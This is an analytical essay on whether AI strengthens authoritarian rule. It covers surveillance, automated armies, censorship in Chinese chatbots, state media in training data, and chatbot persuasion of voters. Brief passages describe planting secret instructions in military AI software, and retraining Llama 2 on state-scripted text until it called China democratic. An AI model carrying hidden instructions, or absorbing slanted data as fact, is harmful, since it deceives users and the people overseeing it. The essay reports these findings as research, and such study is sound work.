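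Fear can make up for some of what surveillance software misses. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff," named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Citizens who believe that the software detects everything will censor themselves even if it detects little. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. That is plausible for a camera that a mask can fool, but less so for a system that makes mistakes and still sends people to prison, because an unpredictable threat can also be frightening.

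### Does a ruler still need people?

Every autocrat so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides, and on workers, who can strike. Iran's rulers, for example, needed men who were willing to shoot. The most far-reaching version of Harari's argument is that AI will end autocrats' dependence on other people.

Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) supplies some of the history that Harari's 2018 essay left out. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and higher taxes. Industry also came to need educated workers, which gave them bargaining power. If machines do the fighting and the work, elites lose these reasons to share power, though they might still provide basic services to keep the public quiet, as the Gulf states do. The argument explains why rulers extend the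 vote better than it explains why they would succeed in taking it away. Von Knebel deliberately concentrates on transitions that leaders began or helped along, not on revolutions, which makes democracy look more like something rulers grant. Retired people in democracies also keep their votes, although they neither work nor fight.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation would weaken two checks on governments. The first is that a government cannot antagonize its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. The second is that citizens can revolt as a last resort, which an AI-equipped state might predict and shut down. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) argues in stronger terms that a small class of owners could enforce its rule with autonomous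 weapons, surveillance and personalized propaganda, which "cannot be undermined by human dissent" because they need no human cooperation. It adds that such an order might be uniquely stable.

Amodei shares much of this view. He writes that there is often a limit to how inhumane people will be when carrying out orders, and that an autocracy run with AI would not have this limit. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. His main fear about such weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button," letting a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's consent. Like Harari, he also worries that people the economy no longer needs may lose their political power.

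Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and wants democracies to deny it advanced chips. But he also worries about democracies, because their safeguards against turning the army on the public may not work when the tools need so few operators. He considers AI companies, his own industry, a danger as well. Drones can fight drones and better defenses can stop cyberattacks, he argues, but only with equally powerful AI, which ordinary citizens would not have. Even a balance of power between states could leave each government free to repress its own people.

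Critics doubt Amodei's motives. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hurt open models, and that Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks made a similar charge. Amodei rejects the charge. A commercial interest is a good reason to check his forecasts of when such AI will arrive, but the point about soldiers does not depend on who makes it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* made it a year earlier.

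A more practical objection is that rulers are still far from this independence. Von Knebel doubts that drones will replace all military personnel soon, and notes that autonomous weapons may also spread to rebels and other non-state groups. Beraja and colleagues found modest substitution in China, where police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The software replaced some patrols, but people still had to deal with what it found.

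Automation could also make the ruler less safe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because an insider could plant secret instructions in the software or an enemy could hack it and take control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while one using highly advanced AI might need only a small group. A dictator could watch a few hundred engineers more closely than an army of conscripts, but a single disloyal engineer might be able to do what once required a division of rebel soldiers.

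*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they cannot frighten an autonomous program into obedience and will have growing numbers of unemployed and disaffected citizens. The first reason is close to Harari's own argument. The danger from unemployment depends on whether AI takes people's jobs before it can replace the police. If it does, the regime will face an angry public with an unreliable police force. The anger may not matter much if the police are replaced first. A coup would not necessarily help the public either, because whoever seized an automated army would need soldiers' consent as little as the ruler they had removed.

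## Will states capture the tools that inform citizens?

A ruler who controls what people learn about the world has less need to watch or arrest them. Newspapers, websites and social media accounts are hard to control because there are so many of them. Chatbots may be easier to control because they give a single answer to questions that people once took to several sources, and because only a limited number of companies can afford to build the large language models behind them, as Freedom House noted in *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023). A state can own such a company, license it or threaten it. Censorship by chatbot can also be harder to notice than a blocked website, because people who get a fluent answer may never learn that it left out something important.

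A state can capture the AI tools that inform citizens without reducing the market to one chatbot. In China, 611 generative AI services had completed mandatory registration by November 2025, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). Users there can choose among hundreds of services, all registered by the same regulator.

### What Freedom House counted

Freedom House, an American nonprofit that promotes democracy, has published its survey of internet freedom since 2011. The 2023 edition covered 70 countries from June 2022 to May 2023. Analysts scored each country out of 100 using 21 indicators. Global internet freedom fell for the 13th year in a row.

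| What Freedom House found | Countries | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laws requiring or encouraging platforms to remove disfavored speech automatically | at least 22 | How much the platforms removed |
| Generative AI used to distort political or social issues | at least 16 | Who used it, and whether anyone believed it |
| Progovernment commentators manipulating online discussion | at least 47 | How many of them used AI |
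| Governments blocking political, social or religious websites | 41, a record | Whether AI played any part |

These counts show how widespread the practices are, but not how much AI contributed to the decline. A country counts once whether its government blocked a single website or, like Belarus's, more than 9,000. The decline also began more than a decade before ChatGPT. Estimating AI's effect would require a comparison like the one Beraja and colleagues made between Chinese prefectures.

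The figure of 16 counts countries, whether or not the government was responsible for the AI-generated material. It includes Pakistan, where former prime minister Imran Khan, then in conflict with the military-backed establishment, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police. It also includes the United States, where accounts affiliated with Donald Trump's and Ron DeSantis's campaigns used AI-generated material to attack each other's candidate. Freedom House thinks 16 is probably too low, because researchers often cannot tell whether something was made with AI.

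The individual cases are better evidence of what automation adds. In early 2023, India ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Indian rules then required both platforms to scan automatically for any other post that shared it, so the order continued to apply without further effort by officials. Vietnam requires platforms to remove "toxic" content within a day, which in practice only software can do, and has explicitly told companies to use AI.

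Later editions describe further decline. In Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), 27 of 72 countries got worse and 17 improved. Over 15 years, the indicator for manipulation of online information had fallen more than any other. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, reports that 16 of 38 countries got worse and eight improved. Freedom House had paused coverage of the other 34, so the totals are not comparable. The reduced coverage also calls for caution about the figure Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) quote in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, that only 9.1 percent of internet users live in countries rated Free. The US government, which helped pay for the 2023 edition along with Google and Amazon, has since withdrawn its funding.

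### The digital dictator's dilemma

Online controls help undemocratic leaders but also anger the public. Freedom House calls this trade-off the digital dictator's dilemma. Automated removal may ease it, because when a platform's software deletes a post, the state's role stays hidden, and the user may blame the company or not notice at all. This is plausible, but Freedom House has not measured whether people are less angry as a result.

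Hidden censorship may be enough in ordinary times, but Iran shows that a frightened government still shuts down the internet, even though this angers the public. Iran's advanced filtering could not cope with the mass protests of 2022, so the authorities cut connections. In January 2026 they imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, they kept most of the population offline for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. By May, providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

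Chatbots can also undermine censorship in ways beyond Harari's example, in which a chatbot takes a constitution's promise of free speech literally. Developers train the leading models on text from the global internet, including facts that closed countries suppress, so a user may learn from a chatbot what a blocked website would have told them. China evidently took this seriously. In February 2023 its regulators told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023) also reports that researchers have trained algorithms against real censors in China, Iran and Kazakhstan to find new ways around them.

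Governments can respond by sponsoring their own chatbots. In 2025, Russia and Belarus announced a plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values," and Iran designed a national platform to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet. But many such projects still depend on American or Chinese chips and cloud services.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values," and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the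 five American models refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weakness alone does not explain the Chinese models' refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect, which fits the view that regulation caused the refusals. But that is only one model, and they do not claim to have proved the cause.

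A cleverer test holds the model constant. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government. One version named Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third invented places. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version. They also refused to help organize people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the organizers supported the government. Censors on Chinese social media have similarly tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together. The models were cruder and also refused some plain criticism, which a ruler might have found useful as feedback.

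Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence when they compared Chinese and American models as groups. The gap between the groups' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.24), and the effect disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models. Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence operations. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96 percent of benign claims but only 18 percent of claims critical of China, while ten of the 19 models tested, from several countries, showed a drop of less than ten points. A safety test that rewards all refusals would raise DeepSeek's score for this censorship.

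Users who get a refusal, or an error message such as "Content Exists Risk," at least know that something is missing. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned that message instead of an answer when *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited it on 646 sensitive topics. Newer models may give users less warning. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing* (2026), Guang Yang, Liu and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, the share of answers that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8 to 33 percent, while refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 percent. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade." A keyword search caught 73 percent of the refusals but less than 5 percent of the slanted answers.

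This is the best evidence that control is becoming harder to see, but it comes from one company's small, downloadable models, and the generations differ in size and design. Other AI models judged the answers, and human experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted. The AI judges missed more than half of the answers the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher.

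### State media in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot without giving its developer any orders, because models learn from what the government has published. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64 percent of the total, that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

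To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on it. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model answered questions about China's government more favorably than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, it described China as democratic when asked whether the country was an autocracy, according to Fortune (2026).

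Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's own language were more favorable to its government where the press was less free. Good Authority has published a newer version of this comparison, using GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, that shows the same pattern.

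The language comparisons are correlations, and people who write in Chinese may differ from people who write in English for reasons besides state media. The experiment shows cause and effect, but its extra training used only state media, which is much more concentrated exposure than 1.64 percent of a large collection. Together, the comparisons and the experiment make it likely that censorship at home already affects chatbots built abroad. This weakens the hope that foreign chatbots will carry censored facts into closed countries, since people there will mostly ask in their own language.

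### Can a chatbot change people's votes?

Biased answers matter politically only if they change minds, and Harari feared in 2018 that software would manipulate voters so well that elections became a puppet show. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested something close to this. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training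 a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. Models persuaded mainly by offering many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. These effects are larger than those of most political advertising but far smaller than Harari feared. Participants had agreed to the conversation, and no rival chatbot argued back. A government that controlled every chatbot in a country could come closer to those conditions than a campaign in a democracy can.

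### Pressure on companies in democracies

Democratic governments usually can't dictate chatbots' answers, but they can investigate companies and decide whose products to buy. Freedom House reported in 2025 that two American regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had threatened or carried out politicized investigations of media and technology companies, often over constitutionally protected speech. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. That month Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." A government is entitled to set standards for what it buys, and companies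 may still sell other models to the public. But the government decides what counts as neutral, and a company may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

India has gone further with a February 2026 rule on labeling AI-generated content, which also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove anything the authorities flag. That leaves little time to consider whether the request is justified.

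Unlike in China, companies and citizens can still fight back. By June 2026, nineteen American states had passed laws requiring age checks on social media, and lawsuits had put most of them on hold. Vesteinsson gives the United States 73 points out of 100, the same as the year before, when its score fell by three.

### Would the proposed defenses survive capture?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, offers a working example of democratic resilience. After students occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China, volunteer programmers built vTaiwan, an online process for discussing new laws. It uses Polis, a program in which people write short statements and vote on other people's but cannot reply, which reduces the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group. In 2015, supporters and opponents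 of Uber used vTaiwan to find common ground on matters such as insurance and licensing, and the government drew on the results for its new rules. In 2024, the digital ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to recruit citizens for an online discussion of scams, and parliament then made platforms share responsibility for fraudulent advertisements.

Tang says those advertisements fell by more than 90 percent, and that approval of the government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent in 2020. The rise in approval is little evidence of what software can do, because the two figures are for different presidents and by 2020 Taiwan had just handled the start of the pandemic unusually well. Taiwan is also small, rich and somewhat united by a threat from abroad. Its example can show that digital tools are compatible with a healthy democracy, but one country isn't enough to show that they produce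 one.

A government that wanted to capture vTaiwan could limit it to harmless topics or ignore it, since its conclusions are not binding. Volunteers could keep running the open-source software, but they could not change a law with it. Freedom House's 2023 edition describes a more encouraging case in Taiwan, where outside experts investigated website blocks and got the authorities to admit that police had skipped the required judicial oversight. The experts succeeded because they were free to investigate the state and embarrass it.

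Harari wants to ban bots that pose as people, and he compares the ban to laws against counterfeit money. Such bots are a real problem. In Kyrgyzstan, one group reportedly paid $350,000 for a network that created 150 fake profiles a day. But participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to AI and were still persuaded, so labeling bots would not end manipulation. Enforcing the ban is also dangerous. The simplest way to prove that an account belongs to a person is to check an identity document, and a captured state could use those checks to identify its critics while running bots of its own. Many governments that employ covert commentators probably would. A bill in Turkey, where people go to prison for criticizing the president, would already tie social media accounts to a government identity system in the name of child protection.

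Freedom House proposes rights-based rules, including independent audits of AI systems, a right to have a person review an automated decision, and a requirement that courts decide whether speech is illegal. Courts have sometimes protected speech even in fairly repressive countries. In January 2023, Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down part of a law that the authorities had used to imprison critics. Careful wording in a law offers less protection. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí exempted journalism from its law against AI-generated disinformation, but in May 2026 the authorities used the law to arrest two journalists who had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was made with AI. Rules made by executive order are also easy to undo. In 2023, Freedom House urged the Biden administration to complete an executive order on AI.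 Biden signed it that October, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

A statute would last longer, but a government that controlled the regulator could use audits for its own purposes. China already inspects chatbots before release. An American or European audit would differ because a company could challenge it before an independent judge, so these rules depend on the self-correcting mechanisms they are supposed to protect.

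In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) consider AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, as both a threat to democracy and a possible support for it. An agent that worked only for its user could compare sources, point out manipulation and help with official paperwork. No country has tried this proposal yet, and no experiment has tested it. It would fail badly if the agent ran on a company's servers and the state captured it, because the state could then influence the adviser that a citizen trusts most, and perhaps read everything the citizen tells it.

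An agent on the user's own computer would be harder for a state to reach. But Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China even in models that anyone can download, and the slanted Qwen models were also downloadable, so users would need to compare models from several countries. A downloaded model would keep working through a shutdown like Iran's, but it would have no information about the events that led the government to cut the connection.
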